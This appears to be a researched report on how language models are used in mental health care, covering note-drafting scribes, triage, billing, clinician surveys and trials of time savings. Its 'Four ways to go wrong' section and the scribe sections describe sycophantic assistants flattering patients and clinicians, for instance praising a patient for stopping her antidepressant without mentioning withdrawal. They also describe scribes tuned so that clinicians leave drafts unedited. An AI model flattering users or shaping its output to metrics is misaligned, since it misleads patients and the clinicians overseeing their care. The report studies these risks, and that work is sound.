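# Language models in mental health work beyond therapy chatbots: where they are used and what can go wrong

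## What is a language model asked to do in mental health work, and how can it go wrong?

A large language model is a computer system that has learned from very large amounts of text and responds to text with new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. In mental health care, most public attention has gone to chatbots that try to act as therapists, but clinics mostly want language models for routine tasks. They use them to draft notes, sort referral letters, prepare insurance claims and play the patient so that trainee counsellors can practise. Patients also take their troubles to general chat assistants, which were not built for mental health care. This report covers those uses and what can go wrong in them, but not chatbots built to deliver therapy.

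Reviews group the tasks in different ways. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into six groups: finding and diagnosing illness, helping clinicians make decisions, supporting treatment, keeping notes and tracking progress, teaching patients about their condition, and keeping patients involved in their care. Billing is not a separate group, although it is one of the tasks that clinics most want to hand over. *Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (McLeod, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separates patient-facing from clinician-facing uses. This division is probably more useful for judging risk, because a clinician can correct a bad draft before it does harm, while a patient alone at home has nobody to correct the model's mistakes.

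### Questionnaires, classifiers and language models

Much of what people in this field call "AI" is older technology, and the differences affect what can go wrong.

The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, with higher totals meaning worse symptoms. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way, with seven questions and a top score of 21. Anyone can check the total by hand, and the same answers always give the same score. Software can apply if-then rules to the answers, such as alerting a clinician whenever a patient scores above zero on the PHQ-9's self-harm question. Rules can also imitate conversation. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* describes how ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did this with predefined scripts and no real understanding.

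A classifier instead learns from thousands of past cases which features went with which outcomes. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, a paper on AI in another branch of medicine, gives the example of models that hospitals have used to predict sepsis. A suicide-risk classifier might take a patient's age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past admissions and return the probability of a suicide attempt within 90 days. This estimate may be badly wrong, but a hospital can compare it with what later happened. The classifier cannot write a letter or answer any question except the one its developers trained it to answer.

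Training a language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next, given the text so far. Developers then refine it, often by having people rate its answers and training it to give more of the kind that rate well. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because replies are generated this way and not written in advance, the same question can get different answers on different days, and a sentence can be fluent with nothing in the source material to support it. Such a sentence is usually called a hallucination. The opposite fault is an omission, where the model's text leaves out something important from the source.

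Products blur these categories. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, note that language models can help to score the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. If a model does this from a conversation, the result looks like an ordinary questionnaire score, even though the model inferred the answers and the patient never gave them. Concerns about AI can also get mixed up with other changes to care. In March 2026, mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, went on strike partly over changes to triage, the step that decides how urgently a person needs care and from which service. According to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, the strikers feared that AI would take over their jobs. A triage clinician among them said that her 10 to 15 minutes of screening had been replaced by an electronic visit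 or by unlicensed operators following a script. Kaiser told NPR that it was evaluating an AI tool for helping members into care but was not yet using it.

### One patient, from referral to discharge

Denise, an invented patient, is 43, drives a city bus, and shares custody of her son with the husband she left last year. She has slept badly and felt low for months, and she took an overdose when she was 19. Her family doctor refers her to a mental health clinic.

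A language model may summarise a two-page referral letter, copy the medication and past treatment into a form, flag a missing phone number, and draft the acknowledgement. Information about risk, such as a past overdose, is harder to handle because clinicians tend to record it in narrative text, often in wording that *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* describes as "indirect, negated, or context-dependent". For example, "No thoughts of suicide since the overdose" is reassuring on the whole, even though it contains the words "suicide" and "overdose".

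Triage comes next. Denise fills in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 online, and an intake assistant may ask her follow-up questions in free text. A model may then use the form, the letter and her replies to suggest a level of urgency and a service. Researchers have built language models for this purpose, and the review *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) cites one. A clinic could also do the whole step with a cut-off score instead of a language model.

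At Denise's first appointment, an AI scribe records the conversation and a language model drafts the clinical note. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, argue that the draft mixes three operations that clinicians ought to keep apart. The history section reorganises what Denise said, so a clinician can largely check it against the recording. The mental status examination should describe how she looked, moved, spoke and thought. A physician examining a chest may say "lungs clear" aloud for the scribe to pick up, but a psychiatrist does not tell a patient that she looks unkempt and avoids eye contact. The model has to infer those findings from a transcript, and some of them, such as eye contact or the smell of alcohol, are not in the audio either. For the assessment and plan, the model mostly transcribes what the psychiatrist says if she explains the plan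 aloud at the end of the visit. If she cuts the explanation short, the model may fill the gap with its own reasoning. The psychiatrist sees all three sections in the same typeface, and they appear equally authoritative.

In the United States, staff or software then translate the note into diagnosis and procedure codes, which the clinic sends to the insurer as a claim for payment. A model may suggest codes, prompt the psychiatrist to add missing detail, or draft a letter that justifies further sessions. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that such tools can help with time-consuming tasks such as billing and updating records. Smith and Judeh (2026) point out in *A prebill control plane for record integrity* that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, requires the medical record to support each service billed. The note about Denise therefore has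 to both inform the next clinician and support the claim, and a tool that improves it for one purpose may not improve it for the other.

Denise's weekly therapist is newly qualified and meets with a supervisor. A model may summarise session transcripts for the supervisor or rate the therapist's questions against a list of skills. The therapist may also have practised on a simulated patient before meeting real ones. Hu and colleagues describe virtual patients with varied symptoms and ways of talking, with whom trainees can practise interviewing and crisis management. A poor simulation may harm Denise indirectly, by teaching her therapist bad habits.

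At one in the morning, Denise asks a chat assistant whether her tablets cause nightmares, whether she was right to refuse her husband an extra weekend with their son, and whether she has to tell her employer about the diagnosis. Nobody at the clinic knows about this, and no clinician reads the answers.

When the patient finishes treatment, a model may draft the discharge summary from everything in her file, much of which a model has also drafted.

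### Why mental health records are different

Psychiatric diagnosis relies mostly on what the patient says, how she says it, and how the clinician interprets it. Psychiatrists rarely have anything like an X-ray to recheck when they doubt a report. Blood tests can rule out a thyroid disorder that mimics depression, but no routine test confirms depression itself. Leung and colleagues add that some symptoms are themselves features of speech, such as disorganised talk in psychosis and unusual talkativeness in mania. Language models are good at turning rambling speech into orderly prose, which is a particular hazard in psychiatric notes because it can remove evidence of a symptom.

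Small differences in wording also matter. Roth and Ayers compare "denies suicidal ideation" with "does not endorse suicidal ideation". The first implies that the clinician asked directly and the patient said no, while the second shows that the clinician considered the risk but leaves open whether she asked. They make a similar point about "cluster B traits" (a group of personality features that includes emotional instability) and "borderline personality disorder". A psychiatrist may choose the softer term because the diagnosis is still uncertain or the patient is not ready for it. If a model substitutes the firmer term, the note still reads well, so only a psychiatrist who remembers that unstated judgement can detect the change.

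Roth and Ayers count five audiences for a psychiatric note: the clinical team, the payer, the courts, the patient, and the psychiatrist who writes it. American patients have had a right to immediate access to their notes since 2021. Roth and Ayers include the psychiatrist because writing a note helps her work out what she thinks, and reviewing a finished draft may not help in the same way. That last claim is their inference, and nobody has tested it for AI-drafted psychiatric notes.

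A wrong entry in Denise's mental health records can do even more harm outside the clinic, where a wrong entry about a sprained ankle would rarely matter as much. If she and her husband go to court over their son, her records may become evidence about her fitness as a parent. Her employer or a licensing authority may want proof that she is safe to drive a bus. A life or disability insurer may ask for her history before it sets a price. If her condition worsens, what clinicians have written about her risk may affect whether a hospital can hold her against her will. In England, detention for treatment under the Mental Health Act normally requires written recommendations from two doctors.

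Privacy law protects mental health information less than many patients assume. In the United States, the federal health privacy rule generally treats all health information the same way, according to the federal health department's guidance, *Does HIPAA provide extra protections for mental health information*. The exception is "psychotherapy notes". According to the law firm Holland & Hart's guide, *HIPAA, Psychotherapy Notes, and Other Mental Health Records*, these are a professional's notes on what people said in a counselling session, and they qualify only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the record. A scribe's draft that goes straight into the main record does not qualify, even if its contents are intimate.

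### Four ways to go wrong

Some failures are plain malfunctions. If a scribe mishears "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the mistake is dangerous but doesn't result from what the scribe was designed to do. Alignment risk is the risk that a system serves what it was trained or bought for, such as approval, fluent text or speed, instead of what the patient's care needs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI's own propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. Its term "goal misspecification" is closer to alignment risk and means that the objective developers set is an imperfect stand-in for the one they meant. Alignment risk can also come from the buyer's objectives. Suppose that Denise's clinic chose its scribe because clinicians rarely edit the drafts, and the vendor keeps tuning the product to that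 measure. The scribe reduces her long, contradictory account of the overdose to one smooth sentence that nobody edits, and the next clinician never learns that she gave two versions.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) explains that this behaviour comes from the model's design, training data and training objectives, rather than from a wish to please, as it would in a human flatterer. Rewarding the answers that people rate highly is one obvious way to produce it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement with a stated claim from social sycophancy, which affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can disagree with a user and still be socially sycophantic. If a user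 says "I think I did something wrong", a model that contradicts them may be telling them what they hoped to hear. Or suppose Denise tells a chat assistant that she has stopped her antidepressant because it made her feel flat, and asks whether that was sensible. The assistant might praise her for listening to her body and leave out that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Clinicians are exposed too, for example when a psychiatrist asks a model to confirm a hunch.

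Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Roth and Ayers give an example that fits Denise with little change. She sits slumped and hardly moves, but the model has only a transcript of her coherent answers. Its draft note therefore records "normal psychomotor activity" and an assessment that suits routine outpatient care. Her psychiatrist is running late, sees that the observation and the plan agree, and signs the note. The psychiatrist might have noticed either error alone, but together they seem to confirm each other, even though the model produced both from the same incomplete transcript.

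Record drift is slower. What records say, and how they say it, gradually changes because a model drafts them and later entries build on earlier ones. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, observe that models now both read the record and write to it. They distinguish bloat, the build-up of machine-written summaries, from distortion, a subtle change of meaning that falls short of inventing facts. In their example from cancer care, a doctor mentions recurrence only because the patient keeps asking, and writes that it is unlikely, but a model takes it for a real possibility. In Denise's file, the psychiatrist mentions bipolar disorder in March because Denise's sister has it and Denise is worried, and writes that it is unlikely. A model's summary in June lists "possible bipolar disorder", the discharge summary in September repeats it, and her next clinic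 works from that summary.

Smith and Judeh acknowledge that clinicians were copying old errors into new notes long before language models, but they worry that AI can make this faster, more widespread and harder to see. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, suggest that reviewers may miss machine errors because they may be more uniform from note to note than human ones. The text can also remain in the record after the patient's treatment ends and enter later datasets. Developers may then train new models on it, a loop that *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes. A clinician who checks one note against one session is unlikely to notice these problems, because each note may fairly summarize the one before.

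## How many clinicians use language models, and for which tasks?

In most surveys from 2025 and 2026, a little over half of mental health clinicians say they have used AI for work. Far fewer use it every week, and about one in eight to one in five use it to write clinical notes. These figures come from people who chose to answer, so the true shares are probably lower. Most of the surveys ask about "AI" rather than language models, but the tasks clinicians report, such as drafting emails or explaining a diagnosis in plain words, are mostly language-model tasks.

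### Psychologists and psychiatrists in the United States

The American Psychological Association's survey has the soundest sampling. Petrova (2025), in *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care*, explains that the association listed more than 126,000 licensed psychologists from state records and invited 30,000 of them at random. In September 2025, 1,742 psychologists completed the survey, a response rate of 6.6%. Of these, 56% used AI tools at work, up from 29% in 2024. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*, 29% used AI at least once a month, up from 11% a year earlier, and 8% used it daily. Nearly half of the psychologists who used AI therefore did so less than once a month.

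The rise from 2024 is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from a change in who answered, because the 2025 sample had the highest proportion of early-career psychologists in the survey's history, and they may be more willing to try new software. But Petrova describes the shift towards younger respondents as slight, so it can hardly explain most of a 27-point increase. The 2026 edition does not seem to be out yet. In a separate American Psychological Association survey about chatbots in April 2026, 77% of psychologists reported that their patients use AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

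The American Psychiatric Association, which represents medical doctors, surveyed more than 2,000 practising members in the United States and Canada between 10 January and 1 February 2026. Its infographic *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) puts AI use at 20% for clinical note-taking and 12% for administrative tasks. These figures correct those in its earlier April press release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), which gave 26% and 16%. On its web page *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), the association says that it updated the practice data in June 2026 "with the correct survey results", but it does not explain what had gone wrong.

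Even the corrected figures are hard to reconcile. According to the association's summary, most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice, yet only 40% of respondents said they had not used it. Note-taking and administration add up to 32% at most, so at least 28% of respondents had apparently used AI for something else, or had tried it and stopped. The association has published neither the response rate nor the exact question, so the reason for the mismatch is unclear.

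Looking up research may account for part of the gap, because it is the most common use among American physicians in general. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in almost the same weeks. Respondents reported which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Thirty-nine percent used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. In all, 72% reported at least one use. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

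A smaller survey of psychologists had similar results to the larger one. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) reports on 528 people, most of them members of the Register, a credentialing body. In October 2025, 56.9% of them had used AI for work in the previous six months. On average, they were 55 years old and had practised for 25 years, so AI use is not confined to recent graduates. Among those who had not used it, 71% gave ethical concerns as a reason, 70% patient privacy and 69% accuracy. Only one in five of the full sample agreed, even somewhat, with the statement "I trust AI".

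### Other countries and other professions

Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, surveyed 766 clinicians in 30 countries between January and March 2026, but more than half worked in Germany and 98% in rich countries. Of the respondents, 54.6% said they had purposely used a generative AI tool in their psychotherapy practice at least once. Among those users, 85% had used ChatGPT, and only eight people named Heidi, a product designed to write clinical notes. Employers seem to have had little influence on whether clinicians used AI, as 18% of respondents said their employer or professional body had encouraged it and 8% said it had forbidden it.

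*Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,077 psychologists and students, conducted with Sweden's national psychologists' association in January and February 2026. About 30% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, and more than a third had never used it there.

British counsellors report less use. In the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society's 2026 member survey (NCPS, 2026), 58.7% of respondents used no AI-enabled tool in their practice. More than half were 55 or older, but the National Register's psychologists were no younger, so age is probably not the main reason for the difference. Having less paperwork may matter more. Most British respondents work in private practice, and half spend four hours a week or less on administration, supervision and training combined. American psychologists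 can lose hours each day to paperwork and insurers' requirements, according to Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, quoted by Petrova.

Good figures for other professions are scarce. The American Counseling Association surveyed more than 770 American counsellors with the television station NBC New York, in the same project as the psychiatrists' survey. Its *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) gives their opinions about AI and their views of how the public uses it, but nothing about their own use. Blease and colleagues included nurses and social workers, but put them in a mixed group of 133 people with trainees, occupational therapists and others. The lack of good figures for nurses is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how much of a psychiatric record a model has drafted, because nurses staff most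 psychiatric wards, where several people write in the same record every day.

### The tasks in order of use

Surveys usually give each task as a percentage of AI users, which makes it look more common than it is. In the National Register's survey, for example, 31.6% of AI users wrote session notes with AI, but those 93 people were 17.6% of all respondents. The table converts the figures to shares of all respondents, in rough order of use. A dash means the survey has no published figure for the task.

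| Task | US psychologists, 2025 (Becker's Behavioral Health) | National Register of Health Service Psychologists, 2025 | Blease and colleagues, 2026 | Psychiatrists, US and Canada, 2026 | UK counsellors, 2026 (NCPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information or research | – | 22% | – | – | 11% |
| Emails, other writing, administration | 29% | 14% | 23% | 12% | – |
| Explanations, patient materials, other content | 18% | 20% | 22% | – | – |
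| Treatment plans or recommendations | – | 12% | 23% | – | – |
| Session notes, dictation, transcription | 12% | 18% | 17% | 20% | 13% |
| Summaries of notes or articles | 18% | – | 9% | – | – |
| Reflection on one's own work, supervision | – | – | 18% | – | 2% |
| Help with diagnosis | 4% | – | – | – | – |
| Chat or triage with patients | 3% | – | – | – | 2% |

Looking things up is probably the most common use. It ranked first in the National Register's survey and among American physicians, and Vernmark and Andersson found that searching for information and checking facts was the most common professional use in Sweden. Everyday writing is a close second. KPBS's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds* describes Cami Winkelspecht, a child psychologist in Delaware, who uses AI to make templates for her letters to schools and paediatricians, then writes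 and edits each letter herself.

Clinical notes rank in the middle among the tasks, although they get most of the attention from software companies. The shares are fairly similar across professions and countries, at 12% to 20%, even though the surveys asked different questions. The 12% figure is for dictation, which may not involve a language model.

The surveys disagree most about clinical decisions. Petrova concludes from the American Psychological Association's results that AI tools "have not yet entered the therapy room in a meaningful way", because only 8% of users had help with diagnosis and 5% used chatbots with patients. But in the survey by Blease and colleagues, treatment planning was the most common use, at 42% of users. The answer options explain part of the disagreement. A psychologist who asks ChatGPT to suggest a six-session plan for a patient with panic attacks isn't using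 it to diagnose or to chat with patients, so she might well have ticked "content generation" in the Association's survey. Psychologists also seem fairly comfortable using AI for treatment planning. In the National Register's survey, 49% agreed that this is ethical, compared with 38% for writing session notes.

Blease and colleagues did not ask what clinicians typed in when they planned treatment, or whether they checked the result. Some may have wanted a list of standard exercises, and others a second opinion on a difficult patient. A request for a second opinion risks a sycophantic answer, because the model's only information about the patient comes from a clinician who often already has a view. A third of users in the same survey reported using the models to reflect on their own work, which carries a similar risk. A human supervisor might ask a therapist why she changed the subject when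 the patient mentioned his father, but a chat assistant has only her account of the session and may simply praise her tact.

### What "used at least once" hides

Blease and colleagues asked about any use in a person's career, and they acknowledge that their survey cannot separate a single experiment from a routine. It would count a psychologist who asked ChatGPT for a relaxation exercise once in 2024 as a user, along with one who drafts every note with an AI scribe. Shorter time windows help a little. The National Register asked about six months and also asked how often people used AI. Of those who used it, 19% did so weekly and 10% daily. By that measure, about one in six of all its respondents used AI for work at least weekly, compared with the headline figure of 57%. The Swedish figure of 30% is higher, but both surveys suggest that weekly users are a minority.

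Mixing occasional and regular users also makes the reported benefits harder to interpret. Users in the National Register's survey said AI saved them an average of 3.9 hours a week, which the report describes as close to half a day. The median was two hours, so a few people with very large savings pulled up the average.

The same questions can miss exposure. Blease and colleagues asked only about deliberate use, which leaves out AI features inside other software. Some British counsellors told NCPS that they were unsure whether their tools contained AI, and others listed Zoom and email programs with AI built in. A psychiatrist who never opens ChatGPT may still read a summary that a model wrote for a colleague and base her note on it. She would truthfully answer "no" to most of these surveys, although record drift can affect her patients too. None of the surveys measures how many clinicians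 work from text that a model drafted for someone else.

### Who answers, and what vendors count

The American Psychological Association invited psychologists at random, but more than nine in ten did not take part, so the results could still be biased if AI users were more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as non-users, a true share of 39% would appear in the results as 56%. Nobody knows how much more likely they were to reply, but the difference may be small, because the survey also covered workload, insurance and patient demand, which gave people with no interest in AI other reasons to fill it in. If the bias was similar in 2024 and 2025, the change between the two years is more reliable than either year's figure.

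Surveys that are openly about AI have a bigger problem, because people's views of AI can affect whether they respond. Blease and colleagues recruited through professional associations, mailing lists and personal contacts, who could pass the link on. Of the people who opened the survey, 73% finished it, but the researchers don't know how many saw the invitation and ignored it, and they warn that the method may have attracted clinicians with an interest in AI. Vernmark and Andersson's results make this more plausible, because curiosity was the strongest predictor of whether a psychologist intended to use generative AI at work, and curious people are presumably also more willing to answer 36 questions about it. Strong dislike can bring in respondents too, so the bias could go either way. The American Counseling Association invited its members to give "an early warning" about the possible harms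 of AI as well as to describe its potential, and told them that NBC hoped to use their answers in news stories.

*The 2026 State of AI in Mental Health Practice Report* (2026) comes from Berries, a company that sells AI note-writing software. Of the 343 clinicians who answered between July and September 2026, mostly counsellors and social workers, 79% used AI, and 93% of those users relied on it for session notes. That makes about 74% of the whole sample, nearly four times the highest share for notes in the table. AI use may have grown since the winter, but hardly enough to explain that gap. Recruitment probably explains much of it. What appears to be the questionnaire, *The State of AI in Mental Health Practice 2026* (2026), was a public web form with a prize draw for ten $100 gift cards. If Berries recruited through its own website and mailing list, many respondents were probably its customers.

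Vendors' customer counts, which often appear in advertising and news reports, do not measure how many clinicians use the products. A vendor may count free trials, accounts unused for months, or every employee covered by a hospital's licence. If a clinic buys 40 licences and ten therapists use the software, the vendor can truthfully report 40 users. A therapist who tries three products appears in three vendors' counts. Many vendors also sell to family doctors and physiotherapists, and seldom say how many of their customers work in mental health. The counts can show that a company is growing, but to estimate what share of clinicians use its product, one would also need the number of active customers, their professions, and the total number of clinicians in each profession.

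## How does an AI scribe turn a session into a note, and how much time does it save?

An AI scribe transcribes the session, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, and the clinician corrects and signs the draft. In two randomised trials among clinicians who mostly worked outside mental health, the time saved ranged from almost none to about 20 minutes a day. A London mental health service reported much larger savings, but its clinicians timed themselves, and the lead author later took a part-time job with the company that makes the software.

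### From the microphone to the record

Once the patient has agreed, the clinician usually starts the recording on a phone or through a microphone in the room. The recording captures only sound, so it misses details such as Denise's unwashed hair, as well as anything she says at the door after the psychiatrist has stopped it. She may also say less because she is being recorded. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) describes a study of 103 patients in several specialties, who were more likely to hold back about mental health, sexual health and illicit activity. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry*, Stanton, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked 25 patients and carers at a London child and adolescent clinic a similar question, and 88% (about 22 people) did not feel restricted in what they could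 say.

Software then turns the sound into text, and tone, pace and silence mostly disappear. If the psychiatrist asks Denise about suicide and she waits ten seconds before a flat "no", the transcript may contain only the "no". Roth and Ayers note that a flat or trembling voice is audible on a recording, but most current products analyse only the transcribed words. Some services also remove information on purpose. Talkspace, an American online therapy company, deletes names and other identifying details before it sends a session to the language model, according to McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*. This protects privacy but could make it harder for the model to tell apart two people the patient named.

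The model then drafts the note to a template, which sets the headings and the style. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried a scribe with actors playing patients. The draft marked topics as "not done" if the psychiatrist had not covered them, and one psychiatrist found it useful to learn that they had skipped the patient's forensic history. Another had asked "could you hear any voices", which the draft turned into "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked the translation, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that such wording can imply a more explicit check than took place. The software also left out jokes and words of comfort. The psychiatrists approved, although whether a depressed patient laughs at a joke can be a clinical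 observation.

The draft may also contain information that nobody mentioned in the session. According to The Carlat Report's *Transforming psychiatric documentation*, many systems take medication lists, problem lists and laboratory results directly from the patient's chart, and some learn a clinician's phrasing from her edits. Anathem, the product in the London clinic, links its text to quotations from the transcript so that a clinician can see where a statement came from.

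The clinician then edits the draft. The 17 family doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* spent a nontrivial amount of time editing. Talkspace's app doesn't let therapists submit a note until they have made at least one edit. The rule is meant to stop therapists from accepting drafts passively, but changing one word would presumably satisfy it.

McCrudden and colleagues found that drafts and submitted notes were 93% similar on average. Their measure, the Dice-Sørensen coefficient, is twice the overlap between two texts divided by their combined size, so identical texts score 100%. It treats all words alike, so deleting "not" from "she is not suicidal" in a 200-word note would leave the score above 99%. A high score could mean that the drafts were good or that busy therapists changed little. Talkspace also used the score as a target, revising its instructions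 to the model until the average stayed above 90%. This is a mild real-world example of an alignment risk, in which developers tune a scribe to produce drafts that clinicians leave alone.

Finally, the clinician signs the note and files it. Some scribes are built into the record system, while others are separate products and the clinician has to copy the text across, as *Beyond human ears* describes. Either way, later readers usually cannot tell which sentences came from the patient, the model or the clinician. The recording could settle some doubts, but the clinic has to decide whether to keep it. The Dubai psychiatrists worried about losing a session to a technical fault when they had no notes of their own, but a stored recording of a psychiatric interview is a privacy risk.

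### Three operations in one note

Roth and Ayers divide the note into history, observation and reasoning according to what evidence the software had for each part, and leave aside how the software works internally. Two products can produce identical notes even if one writes the whole note in a single pass and the other uses a different model for each section.

They consider the history section basically sound, because it reorganises what the patient said. But a transcript contains only what people said, while a psychiatrist also documents what she considered. If she thought about Denise's suicide risk but had already assessed it by other means and did not raise it that day, the draft will probably not mention suicide at all. She then has to notice the omission, which may be harder than spotting an incorrect sentence.

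A transcript supports only part of the mental status examination. It can show rambling or disconnected thinking, but not eye contact or movement. Cameras could narrow this gap, but Roth and Ayers argue that readers would still expect this section to report what a clinician saw. A model's entry is an inference from probabilities, even when it is correct, and the note doesn't mark it as one. Better sensors might make wrong entries more plausible and therefore harder to question. Roth and Ayers propose labeling each statement to show whether the software transcribed or inferred it, and from what.

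In the assessment and plan, the model may add reasoning that the psychiatrist never said aloud. If a patient describes mood swings, it might suggest bipolar disorder, while a psychiatrist who has known her for years might recognise the effects of drug use or a long-standing difficulty with regulating emotion. Roth and Ayers also cite an experiment in which researchers gave a medical language model a cancer case with too little information to determine the stage. When they asked it directly for the stage, it gave a definite one in every trial. Another model flagged the uncertainty.

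The errors can also combine. In Roth and Ayers's example, a depressed patient's draft note wrongly recorded "normal psychomotor activity", and the outpatient plan seemed to confirm it. Visible slowing can be a sign of severe depression, and a psychiatrist who had noted it might have seen the patient sooner or considered admission. A more capable model could not catch this error from the same transcript, because that requires comparing the entry with what the psychiatrist saw. The psychiatrist could make that comparison, and Roth and Ayers advise her to write down her observations, and preferably her impression of the case, before opening the draft. They also want developers to leave fields such as eye contact blank unless the software has a basis for filling them.

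Much of this argument is inference. A transcript does not show eye contact, but the claim that psychiatrists will anchor on a draft (start from its conclusions and adjust too little) comes from research on automation bias in other settings. Roth and Ayers acknowledge that nobody has tested it in AI-assisted psychiatric notes. Their example is hypothetical, and they have no figures for how often such a chain of errors happens. Their article is a personal view based on clinical observation and a selective reading of the literature, and they declare no competing interests.

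A psychiatrist in the Dubai study saw a draft that wrongly described a patient's affect, or outward show of emotion, as "euphoric". But scribes may also help psychiatrists observe more. An actor playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept picking at her dress, and said that psychiatrists with a scribe noticed at once, while those who were typing took longer. The consultations with the scribe always came second, so practice may explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, a scribe could help psychiatrists notice more about a patient but still produce a draft that omits or misstates what they noticed.

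Psychiatrists can get around this by saying their observations aloud. One of the Dubai psychiatrists began telling the patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting", so that the scribe would record it. Roth and Ayers warn that such remarks can disturb rapport with the patient, and a patient who hears that she is fidgeting may stop. Writing the observation down privately avoids these problems but takes some of the time that the scribe was supposed to save.

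### Time saved in general medicine

The first randomised trial of commercial scribes took place at UCLA Health in California from November 2024 to January 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. They measured the time spent on notes using the record system's logs. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users spent 1.7% less, which could easily be due to chance.

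The time saved per note is small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for Nabla users. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla's advantage was about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes a day for a physician who sees 20 patients. But physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all the savings came from those visits, Nabla saved a little over a minute in each one.

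UCLA's department of medicine and public research funds paid for the trial. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the trial recruited participants through leadership referrals and department-wide emails, so they may have been keener on scribes than their colleagues. They came from 14 specialties, but the published summaries do not show whether psychiatry was one of them.

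A second trial found a larger saving. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial of a scribe called Abridge among 66 practitioners in the University of Wisconsin's health system. Three groups started using the scribe at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks, so everyone eventually got it (a stepped-wedge design). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on notes while they had the scribe. Work outside working hours seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

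The Wisconsin health system bought the licences, and Abridge did not fund the trial. The 66 practitioners included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Of these, 54 worked in family medicine, internal medicine or paediatrics, so at most 12 could have worked in mental health. Afshar and Baumann also caution that vendors can update a scribe without notice, so the product may change between week 2 and week 15. For the same reason, results from 2024 and 2025 may not apply to the products on sale now.

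A much larger study, of 8,581 clinicians at five centres, found a result between those of the two trials. epocrates' *AI scribe reduces charting burden, increases visits* (2026) reports that clinicians who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. Their total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, so some of the saved time apparently went into other work in the record. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. The study did not randomly assign clinicians, and the heaviest users may have been those whose work suited a scribe best. It also grouped any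 psychiatrists among the adopters with other medical specialists, a category of 1,080 people according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

People tend to estimate larger time savings than the logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, most clinicians reported saving hours of work each week outside clinic time. The logs showed that frequent users spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour less in a five-day week. The two figures cover slightly different people and kinds of work, but the gap is wide enough to make self-reported savings doubtful.

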